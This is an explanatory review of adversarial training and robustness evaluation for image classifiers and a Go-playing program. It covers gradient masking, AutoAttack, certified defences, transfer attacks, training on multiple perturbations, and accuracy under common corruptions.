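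Adversarial training loses much of its value when it is combined with a defence that masks gradients. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes in colour mostly leave the row unchanged, so an attack has no gradient to follow. Its designers built a special attack for the encoding and trained against it, which appeared to give 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% with a stronger attack, well below what PGD training achieved without the encoding. The special attack had been too weak to find the most harmful changes, so the network had not learned to withstand them.

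#### Later defences failed too

By 2020 almost every new defence came with some kind of adaptive test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 of these defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, usually with simpler attacks than those in the papers that proposed the defences. It also found that combining a new defence with adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone.

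The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A minute change to the image changes which activations survive, so the loss jumps up and down and its local gradient is of little use to an attacker. With adversarial training added, the defence's reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

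Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of gradient masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that don't use gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still sometimes fail.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes that gradient-based attacks miss.
- Raising the limit ε doesn't raise the attacker's success rate.

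Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argued that this is a mistake because the signs do not cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had said the same when they proposed the list.

### AutoAttack

Tailoring an attack to every defence takes skill and time. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning it. It counts an image as a failure for the model if any of four attacks succeeds:

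- APGD-CE is PGD with the usual loss and an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the best point found so far.
- APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the largest loss within a fixed limit.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries to the model and no gradients.

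The second loss corrects a weakness of the first. Suppose a network multiplies all its raw class scores by 1,000. Its labels stay the same, but the probability of the winning class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. PGD then has nothing to follow. The alternative loss, in its basic form, is:

DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 also multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 1,000, so the loss is still −0.5.

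Square Attack is included because it doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. An attack with access to gradients has more information and should normally do better. If Square Attack does better instead, the gradients are probably misleading.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For all but one, the accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model with a published robust accuracy of 31.4% scored 89.48% under APGD-CE and 35.82% under Square Attack, but 0.00% under the other two attacks in AutoAttack. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model scored only three points below its published accuracy.

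On MNIST, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced the accuracy of the network from Mądry and colleagues to 88.56%, while the best gradient-based component left it at 90.57%. This is consistent with the first-order conjecture, which covers only attackers who use gradients, but it shows that PGD and similar attacks missed some harmful changes. A likely reason is that the network's first layer applies thresholds, so the gradient is zero for any pixel below the cutoff.

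AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate robustness. A CIFAR-10 model with the k-Winners-Take-All defence kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a model with that defence to almost zero. AutoAttack also overestimated the MeanSparse model's robust accuracy by about two points. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review, cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences they studied.

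### Some TRADES runs mask their gradients

TRADES is itself a form of adversarial training, and many of the leading CIFAR-10 models use it. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that it sometimes produces masked gradients. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings except for the random seed:

| Run | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
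|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Developers often use accuracy under PGD to decide which version of a network to keep. With these networks, they would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust under AutoAttack.

The risk depends heavily on the settings. A run counted as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With β = 3, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images, seven of ten runs were unstable. With batches of 512, none were. At a batch size of 256, no runs were unstable with β = 6, and all ten were with β = 1.

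The researchers blame the second term of the TRADES loss, which compares the network's predictions for the original and attacked images without using the correct label. A network can make these predictions agree by making the training attack ineffective. In some unstable epochs, the networks even classified attacked training images more accurately than the originals, which suggests that they had overfitted to that attack.

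This finding doesn't undermine the headline results for CIFAR-10, because they come from AutoAttack, whose Square component can expose this kind of masking. Results based on PGD alone lack this check, so they are less reliable. The original TRADES model shows no sign of masking, since its accuracy was 59.43% under Square Attack and between 53% and 56% under each gradient-based component.

### Certified defences

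A certified defence comes with a proof that no change in a stated perturbation set can alter the model's answer for a given image. The proof covers every attack algorithm, including future ones, but only for changes within the set.

Randomized smoothing is the best-known method for large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Moving the original image a short distance moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned this into an exact bound in 2019. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, where p is more than one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the result:

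R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it gives 2.33, so with σ = 0.25, R is about 0.58. In practice the defender estimates p from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

That radius is slightly larger than the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but it covers an ℓ∞ attacker only up to about 2.7/255. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, three times the certified radius.

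The defender also has to choose σ before knowing how large the attack will be. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) found that noise lowered accuracy against small attacks and helped against larger ones. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because every answer requires many runs of the network. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), certified radii are still typically smaller than changes that people can't see.

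On small problems, certificates can nearly remove the uncertainty about how good an attack is. The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison was proven to be at least 93.32% accurate for changes up to 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these figures, so no future attack within that limit can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.64 points. For large perturbations on datasets such as CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein found that certified methods could not match the measured robustness of adversarial training.

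Attackers have responded with changes outside the certified set. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues, which makes changes that are large as measured by the norm but look natural, such as smooth shifts in colour. The attack can cause a certified classifier to issue a certificate for a wrong label. The proof is still correct, because it covers only small changes to the altered image. Certificates also depend on correct software, and Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

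### What happens when the attacker trains again?

Attacks on systems more complex than image classifiers can take days or months to train, so a defender can only train against a few of them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2025) studied this situation using KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human.

In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program that beat the Go program KataGo in 97% of games. It loses to amateurs, but it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It can query KataGo's network but doesn't use its gradients. The allowed "perturbations" are legal moves, so there is no limit ε on their size.

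Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and after each one they trained attackers against the new version of KataGo.

KataGo's developer had built the first defence by adding positions from the ring attack to the training games, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training against this program, using 8% as much computing as the defence, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation of its old strategy. Later versions of KataGo trained on more such positions, but another attacker still won 56% of games against a May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move.

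The second defence was closer to adversarial training on images. The researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo won nearly every game against all the attackers it had trained against, provided it could search a little before moving. The next attacker won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Training that attacker took 26% as much computing as training the defended program.

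A separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% as much computing as the defender, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096, so the nine rounds had made some attacks harder.

For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the convolutional architecture had caused the weakness. A retrained attacker beat the new program in 78% of games.

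In most of these cases the new attacker used the same training algorithm as the old one, so the defences failed because training had covered too few of the attacks that algorithm could find. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring strategy, which people can easily learn to counter, but KataGo did not learn a general rule from the examples.

Some of the results are also encouraging. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, and over the nine rounds the attackers needed 18 times as much as the defender used to train against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program. Their results do not show that PGD training on images has the same weakness, because PGD takes seconds rather than weeks and can run against every version of the network.

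### Attacks made on other robust models

An attacker who can't see a model's parameters can still run PGD against a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that the result also works on the target. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) asked in *Defense That Attacks* whether adversarially trained models make better surrogates.

They assembled 36 network architectures for ImageNet, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. In the main experiment they used eight surrogates, 16 target models, 2,000 photographs and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Their attack follows gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the photograph, which helps it transfer between architectures. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

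| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks on both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. The difference was much larger for adversarially trained targets, which resisted attacks made with ordinary models fairly well but not those made with other adversarially trained models. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, so a change that disrupts those features in one network also disrupts them in others.

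Mądry and colleagues had already found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Their robust network kept 86.0% accuracy against PGD attacks made on an ordinarily trained copy, but only 64.2% against attacks made on an independently trained robust copy. The newer experiment covers many more architectures, but its perturbation limit of 16/255 is four times the usual one for ImageNet. The effect may be weaker at lower limits.

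Transferred attacks don't lower a model's true robust accuracy, which already accounts for every change in the perturbation set. But they matter to a developer who relies on keeping the parameters secret. That developer might test a robust model with attacks made on ordinary networks and find that few succeed, while an attacker could download a public robust model and use it to make attacks that succeed far more often.

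## Does the robustness carry over to new kinds of perturbation and to new data?

The robustness partly carries over. Adversarially trained models usually withstand unfamiliar attacks better than ordinary models do, and they keep some of their robustness when the images change. But in a comparison of 706 models, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 to 31 percentage points under such changes, depending on the dataset and the perturbations used in training. Training on more kinds of perturbation protects models against more of them, but usually weakens protection against the original attack.

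### Two perturbation sets that don't contain each other

The usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 at once, which takes the image to a corner of the permitted box. The ℓ2 length of that change is:

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits each allow changes that the other rules out. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes every colour value by the maximum amount produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm about three and a half times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole 0.5 into one colour value, changing it by 127.5/255, which is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

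Even perfect robustness to ℓ∞ changes would guarantee little robustness to ℓ2 changes, and vice versa. A model that resists all ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 changes only up to a length of 0.031, because a longer change could fall entirely on one pixel value and exceed the ℓ∞ limit. A model that resists all ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 is guaranteed to resist ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255. Small rotations can fall outside both sets, because moving a sharp edge by one pixel can turn a black pixel white.

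Trained networks do better than these guarantees. In OODRobustBench, Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with 49.4% robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ limit used in its training. It averaged 45.5% under two other norm-limited attacks (ℓ∞ limit 12/255 and ℓ2 limit 0.5), but only 19.1% under four attacks that don't use a norm on the pixels. One of these four warps the image, one recolours it, and two make any change that keeps the image visually similar.

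### When resisting one perturbation means failing under another

One model cannot always resist several kinds of perturbation at once. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that, on a simple artificial dataset, no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ changes and ℓ1 changes, whose size is the sum of the absolute changes to all input features.

In a version with specific numbers, every example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the label. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but their sum averages 300 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time.

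An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.06 can shift every weak feature and move their sum from about 300 to about −300, but can barely change the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack and fails under the ℓ1 attack, while one that relies on the sum resists the ℓ1 attack and fails under the ℓ∞ attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that combining the features doesn't help, because every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They proved an almost equally severe result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts.

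On CIFAR-10 the conflict was much milder. The researchers limited ℓ∞ changes to 4/255 and ℓ1 changes to 2,000/255, enough to move seven colour values across their whole range. A network trained only on ℓ∞ changes was 71.0% accurate under the ℓ∞ attack, but only 16.4% accurate when the attacker could use whichever of the two attacks worked on each image. Training only on ℓ1 changes gave 53.1% accuracy when the attacker had the same choice, and training on the worse of the two changes for each image raised this to 61.1%. Without any trade-off, a single network could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy of the ℓ1-trained network under the ℓ1 attack alone.

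The trade-off therefore led to a loss of about five points, whereas leaving ℓ1 changes out of training led to a loss of more than forty. For photographs, omitting a type of perturbation from training seems to matter more than any conflict between types.

A network trained on each kind of change separately can still be vulnerable to combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh also trained a CIFAR-10 network on both ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker could choose either kind, but fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with smaller ℓ∞ changes.

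On MNIST, joint training on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes failed because it caused gradient masking. The network learned the pixel thresholds described earlier. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a pixel past its threshold, but PGD didn't find such changes because there is no gradient below the threshold. Gradient-free attacks found them, and accuracy under all the attacks together was only about 50%.

### Attacks left out of training

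Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured robustness on ImageNet under eight attacks that developers were not allowed to use in training. Some of these attacks overlay a pattern like wood grain, add snowflakes, warp the image or pixelate it. Each runs PGD on the settings of the effect, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, instead of directly on the pixels. The researchers also ran a human study to check that the altered images still showed the same objects.

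| Training of a ResNet-50 | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Mean under the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ℓ∞ changes, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ℓ2 changes, length 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |

Adversarial training helped more against some attacks than others. The network trained against ℓ2 perturbations had 39.7% accuracy under an attack on the compressed JPEG form of the image, but 0.3% under one that overlays coloured polygons.

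Some models without adversarial training did as well as adversarially trained ones. A large ConvNeXt-V2, a recent convolutional network, scored 19.2% under the eight attacks despite having no resistance to the ℓ∞ attack. DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a very large image collection without labels, scored about 27%, slightly more than the best adversarially trained model listed by Kaufmann and colleagues. These models had advantages in size or training data, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is useless. An ordinary ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters scored 9.7%, while an adversarially trained one of the same size scored 22.3%. But a model's ℓ∞ result is a poor predictor of its score under these attacks.

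Stronger training against one perturbation can make a model less robust to others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) reported this in the original version of the same paper, which used six unforeseen attacks. They scored models on a scale where 100 is the level achieved by training directly on the attack being tested. Raising the ℓ∞ training limit from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the ℓ∞ score from 82.6 to 89.1 but lowered the average score under the six unforeseen attacks from 42.2 to 37.5, a drop that testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would not have revealed.

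### OODRobustBench and its 706 models

Li and colleagues took 187 models from RobustBench and other published work, trained others themselves, and ran about 60,700 adversarial evaluations. Their benchmark has 23 dataset shifts. Fifteen are corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity, and the other eight are alternative image collections, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. On all of these shifted images, the attacker uses the same perturbation set as in training.

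Two of the benchmark's six threat shifts use a larger limit or a different norm. The other four are the warping, recolouring and visual-similarity attacks mentioned above. No test combines a new attack with new images, although a real attacker could.

The table gives the average loss of robust accuracy in percentage points. It also gives a predicted ceiling, which is the robust accuracy Li and colleagues would expect under each kind of shift from a model that was perfectly robust in the original test.

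| Training | Loss, dataset shift | Loss, threat shift | Loss, overall | Ceiling, dataset shift | Ceiling, threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 31 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 27 | 22 | 24 | 43% | 52% |

The norm-ball example helps to explain the 42-point loss. Models trained on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 were tested against an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 8/255. In ℓ2 distance, the corners of that ℓ∞ ball are three and a half times as far from the original input as the largest change allowed in training. Another attack used twice the ℓ2 limit from training.

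Some losses were also much larger than average. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models lost 30 points under fog and 38 on artistic renderings of the objects. One model lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the drop in robust accuracy under dataset shift. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the benchmark classified 93.2% of the original images correctly without an attack and 70.7% under attack, so it kept about 76% of its correct answers. On the shifted images, it classified 76.0% correctly without an attack and 44.4% under attack, so it kept only about 58%.

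#### What the original test predicts

For most dataset shifts, a model's robust accuracy on the original images predicted its robust accuracy on the shifted images, with a straight line accounting for more than 90% of the variation between models. The relationship was weaker for noise, fog, reduced contrast and some of the alternative image collections.

Robustness gains on the original test shrink on new data and under new kinds of perturbation. The leading model's robust accuracy was 18.1 points higher than that of the original TRADES model on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but only 12.8 points higher under dataset shift and 9.3 points higher under threat shift. For fog on ImageNet, Li and colleagues estimate that ten extra points on the original test yield roughly one extra point.

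Robustness under one norm-limited attack predicted robustness under another fairly well, even with a different norm or limit, but it predicted robustness to other kinds of attack less well. Among CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ∞ changes, ℓ∞ robustness had almost no relationship to robustness under warping or under the stronger of the two visual-similarity attacks, although models with better ℓ∞ robustness did tend to resist recolouring better.

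The ceilings come from extending these straight lines to 100% robust accuracy on the original test. For ImageNet under dataset shift, the ceiling is 43%. This is a long extrapolation, since no model in the benchmark comes close to 100%, and a new method need not follow the same line. The ceilings are therefore better evidence of what more of the same training would achieve than of what any method could achieve.

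A few methods do better under threat shift than the line predicts. Hypersphere embedding, a form of adversarial training that fixes the length of the network's final representation, gave a CIFAR-10 model 53.8% robust accuracy in the original test and 46.2% under threat shift. A model with the same architecture and standard PGD training scored 53.5% and 27.8%. Li and colleagues didn't investigate why. They used the same attacks on every model, and an attack designed for this defence might remove some of its advantage.

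### Training on several perturbations at once

The simplest repair is to run a separate PGD attack for each norm and train on the most harmful result. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that these separate attacks are too weak, because each ignores the extra room that the other norms allow. They combined them into one attack, called multi steepest descent. At each step it does the following:

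1. Compute the gradient at the current altered image.
2. Take one trial step suited to ℓ∞, one suited to ℓ2 and one suited to ℓ1, and return each to its own permitted set.
3. Keep whichever trial image has the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

The attack can therefore begin with a small change to every pixel and later concentrate on a few. On CIFAR-10, training on this attack gave 47.0% accuracy against an attacker free to use any of the three norms, with limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, while simpler combinations reached 40.6%. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 42.1% to 58.4%.

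These results concern norms included in training, and the benefit for other attacks is less certain. Kang and colleagues found that joint ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training took twice as much computing as ℓ2 training alone, but raised the best average score under unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. Kaufmann and colleagues report a much larger gain on CIFAR-10, from 21.4% to 51.1%, for a method that learns which noise to add during training. But an ordinary ℓ2-trained network of the same design scored 45.8% in their results, so the true advantage may be nearer five points.

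### Measuring changes as people see them

Perceptual adversarial training replaces the norms with an estimate of how different two images look to a person. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, passed both images through a neural network and compared the activations in its layers:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for image x, rescaled so that large layers don't dominate. A small warp can change many pixels while leaving most of these activations similar, so a limit on d can allow warps as well as faint noise. Online workers judged how visible seven kinds of perturbation were, and d matched their judgements well.

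A limit on d has no simple shape like the ℓ∞ box, so an attack can't just clip each pixel. Instead, the main attack searches for an image x′ that maximises:

classification loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The second term is a penalty that is zero while the image stays within the limit ε and grows beyond it. Training uses a faster version of this attack.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues tested models against an attacker who could choose among ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping, recolouring and JPEG attacks. Perceptual training used none of these attacks but gave 32.5% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for training on ℓ2 changes and 0.5% for training on ℓ∞ changes. This is strong evidence that the choice of perturbation set matters. But the full perceptual attack, which draws on a much wider set of changes, reduced even the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy. Perceptual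 training therefore protected against several narrower sets without making models secure against the wider one.

The advantage was smaller in tests by other researchers. On 100 ImageNet classes, Kaufmann and colleagues found that average accuracy under their eight attacks was 26.2% with perceptual training, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-based training. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised the average to 29.5%. Part of the difference from the earlier results comes from averaging over attacks. A model that fails completely under one attack can still have a respectable average, even though its accuracy is zero if the attacker can choose that attack.

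### Treating each attack as a domain

In machine learning, a domain is a source of data with its own characteristics, such as photographs from one camera. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, treated each attack as a separate domain and used a method called risk extrapolation, or REx, to stop a model from doing well on some domains and badly on others. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives its practical form for m domains as:

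R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ + λ · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

Each R is the model's average loss on one domain, and Var is the variance of these losses. Suppose a model has losses of 0.2 and 1.0 under two attacks. The sum is 1.2 and the variance is 0.16, so with λ = 10 the total is 2.8. A model with a loss of 0.7 under both attacks has a higher sum, 1.4, but no variance, so its total is also 1.4. Training minimises the total, so it favours the second model. REx thus reduces performance on the easy attack somewhat to improve it on the hard one.

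Ibrahim and colleagues found that accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 often fell on the easiest domains, which usually included unaltered images. Worst-case accuracy rose by more than this, both for attacks used in training and for some that were not.

Li and colleagues retested several of these repairs on CIFAR-10. The last column averages the warping, recolouring and visual-similarity attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | Same attack, shifted data | Four other attacks |
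|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on ℓ∞ changes | 83.4% | 49.4% | 30.2% | 19.1% |
| Average loss over four attacks | 86.8% | 39.9% | 22.4% | 25.0% |
| Highest loss among four attacks | 84.0% | 25.6% | 13.1% | 30.2% |
| Perceptual, distance from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.6% | 16.8% | 48.4% |
| Perceptual, distance from the model itself | 82.4% | 30.4% | 16.8% | 32.1% |
| Multi steepest descent with REx | 78.0% | 43.3% | 26.2% | 19.0% |

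Multi-attack and perceptual training improved the results in the last column but greatly reduced ℓ∞ robustness. The improvement is partly due to training on similar attacks, since the multi-attack models had trained on warping and recolouring, and the perceptual models on a version of one of the visual-similarity attacks. The networks also differ in size, as the PGD and REx models are ResNet-18s and the others are larger ResNet-50s.

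REx did not improve on plain PGD training in this test. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, who measured the worst case over a set of attacks, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over attacks that were mostly of a different kind. But it suggests that equalising the losses under norm-limited attacks doesn't make a model robust to warping or recolouring.

None of the repairs helped with dataset shift. Every model in the table kept between 51% and 61% of its ℓ∞ robustness on the changed images, and plain PGD training kept the most. This is unsurprising, because the repairs add new perturbations to the same training images.

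### Updating a model after a new attack appears

Developers could also accept that they won't foresee every attack and plan to retrain. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies this problem under the name "continual adaptive robustness". In its example, an organisation deploys a model that resists norm-limited changes, and researchers later publish a warping attack that defeats it. The organisation then needs to update the model quickly so that it resists warping without losing the earlier protection.

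Unlike the other repairs, continual training therefore aims to shorten the time during which a new attack works. It offers no protection before somebody discovers the attack. It also depends on the update covering more than the exact attack that prompted it, which the KataGo updates described earlier failed to do.

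## Does adversarial training help accuracy when the data change and nobody is attacking?

Sometimes it does. Adversarial training with small perturbations can make image classifiers much more accurate on noisy, blurred or pixelated images, but it often makes them less accurate in fog or at low contrast. On photographs and drawings from new sources it makes little difference on average, although one recent study found a clear gain on recordings of birdsong. When a misleading cue in the training data no longer predicts the right answer, adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how strong the cue was and how easy it is to detect. All accuracy figures below are for inputs that no attacker has altered.

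### Noise, blur and weather

CIFAR-10-C, the usual test, applies 15 artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C does the same for ImageNet.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of perturbation limits. An ordinary network averaged 74.6% accuracy on corrupted images. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, and an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 raised it to 83.4%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than two points in both cases. But with the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly worse than without adversarial training.

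This helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) found that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training could greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues point out that such studies used publicly available robust models without adjusting the perturbation limit. A limit that suits defence against attackers can reduce accuracy on clean images so much that the model does worse on corrupted images too.

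The gain nearly disappeared on larger photographs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% with ordinary training, 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and 48.4% with ℓ2 training, even though the researchers had searched for the best perturbation limit for each type of adversarial training.

Simpler methods also did better. AugMix, which blends several ordinary image edits such as rotations, reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 52.3% on the ImageNet subset. Adding a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal activations raised these figures to 88.5% and 54.8%.

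The averages also hide large differences between corruptions. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them at the highest level of severity:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | ℓ2 adversarial training | ℓ∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 34.75% | 70.39% | 80.18% |
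| Glass blur | 48.95% | 71.34% | 77.10% |
| Pixelation | 42.89% | 79.78% | 85.98% |
| Snow | 73.31% | 83.28% | 83.45% |
| Brightness | 90.69% | 89.37% | 88.15% |
| Fog | 67.03% | 51.08% | 41.00% |
| Low contrast | 36.83% | 19.49% | 16.10% |
| Average of all 15 | 57.75% | 71.00% | 73.78% |

Yi and colleagues report that adversarial training improved accuracy on every ImageNet-C corruption, including fog, and that ℓ2 training raised average accuracy from 14.97% to 36.26%. This is hard to reconcile with the gain of less than one point on the ImageNet subset. Their ordinary network may have been a weak baseline, since its accuracy fell from 74.0% on the original photographs to 33.7% on brightened ones.

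### Why noise and fog have opposite effects

The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are typically more than ten times as large, in ℓ2 length, as the perturbations of length 0.1 that helped most. Such small perturbations may still be useful because, as with the linear "cat" classifier, random noise must be about 55 times as long as the smallest adversarial change to alter a label. A classifier that withstands every change of length 0.1 should therefore withstand most random noise up to a length of about 5.5. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has roughly that length and is easily visible.

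Fog doesn't behave like random noise. It changes neighbouring pixels together, so its effects on the score need not cancel.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) studied this difference by splitting images into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as a sky that pales towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine detail. Noise contains far more high-frequency content than natural images do, and many kinds of blur remove fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies.

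The researchers added patterns of a single frequency to CIFAR-10 images and measured the error rates of three networks. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more resistant to high frequencies but less resistant to the lowest ones. When they added noise only at very low frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

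Yin and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads networks to rely more on low frequencies, which improves accuracy when a corruption damages fine detail but reduces it when the corruption damages the broad pattern. They cite an earlier result in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66% to 55.29%.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. The same researchers added artificial noise with the same average frequency content as fog to the training images. The network became more resistant to low-frequency patterns, as expected, but its accuracy on the most severe real fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

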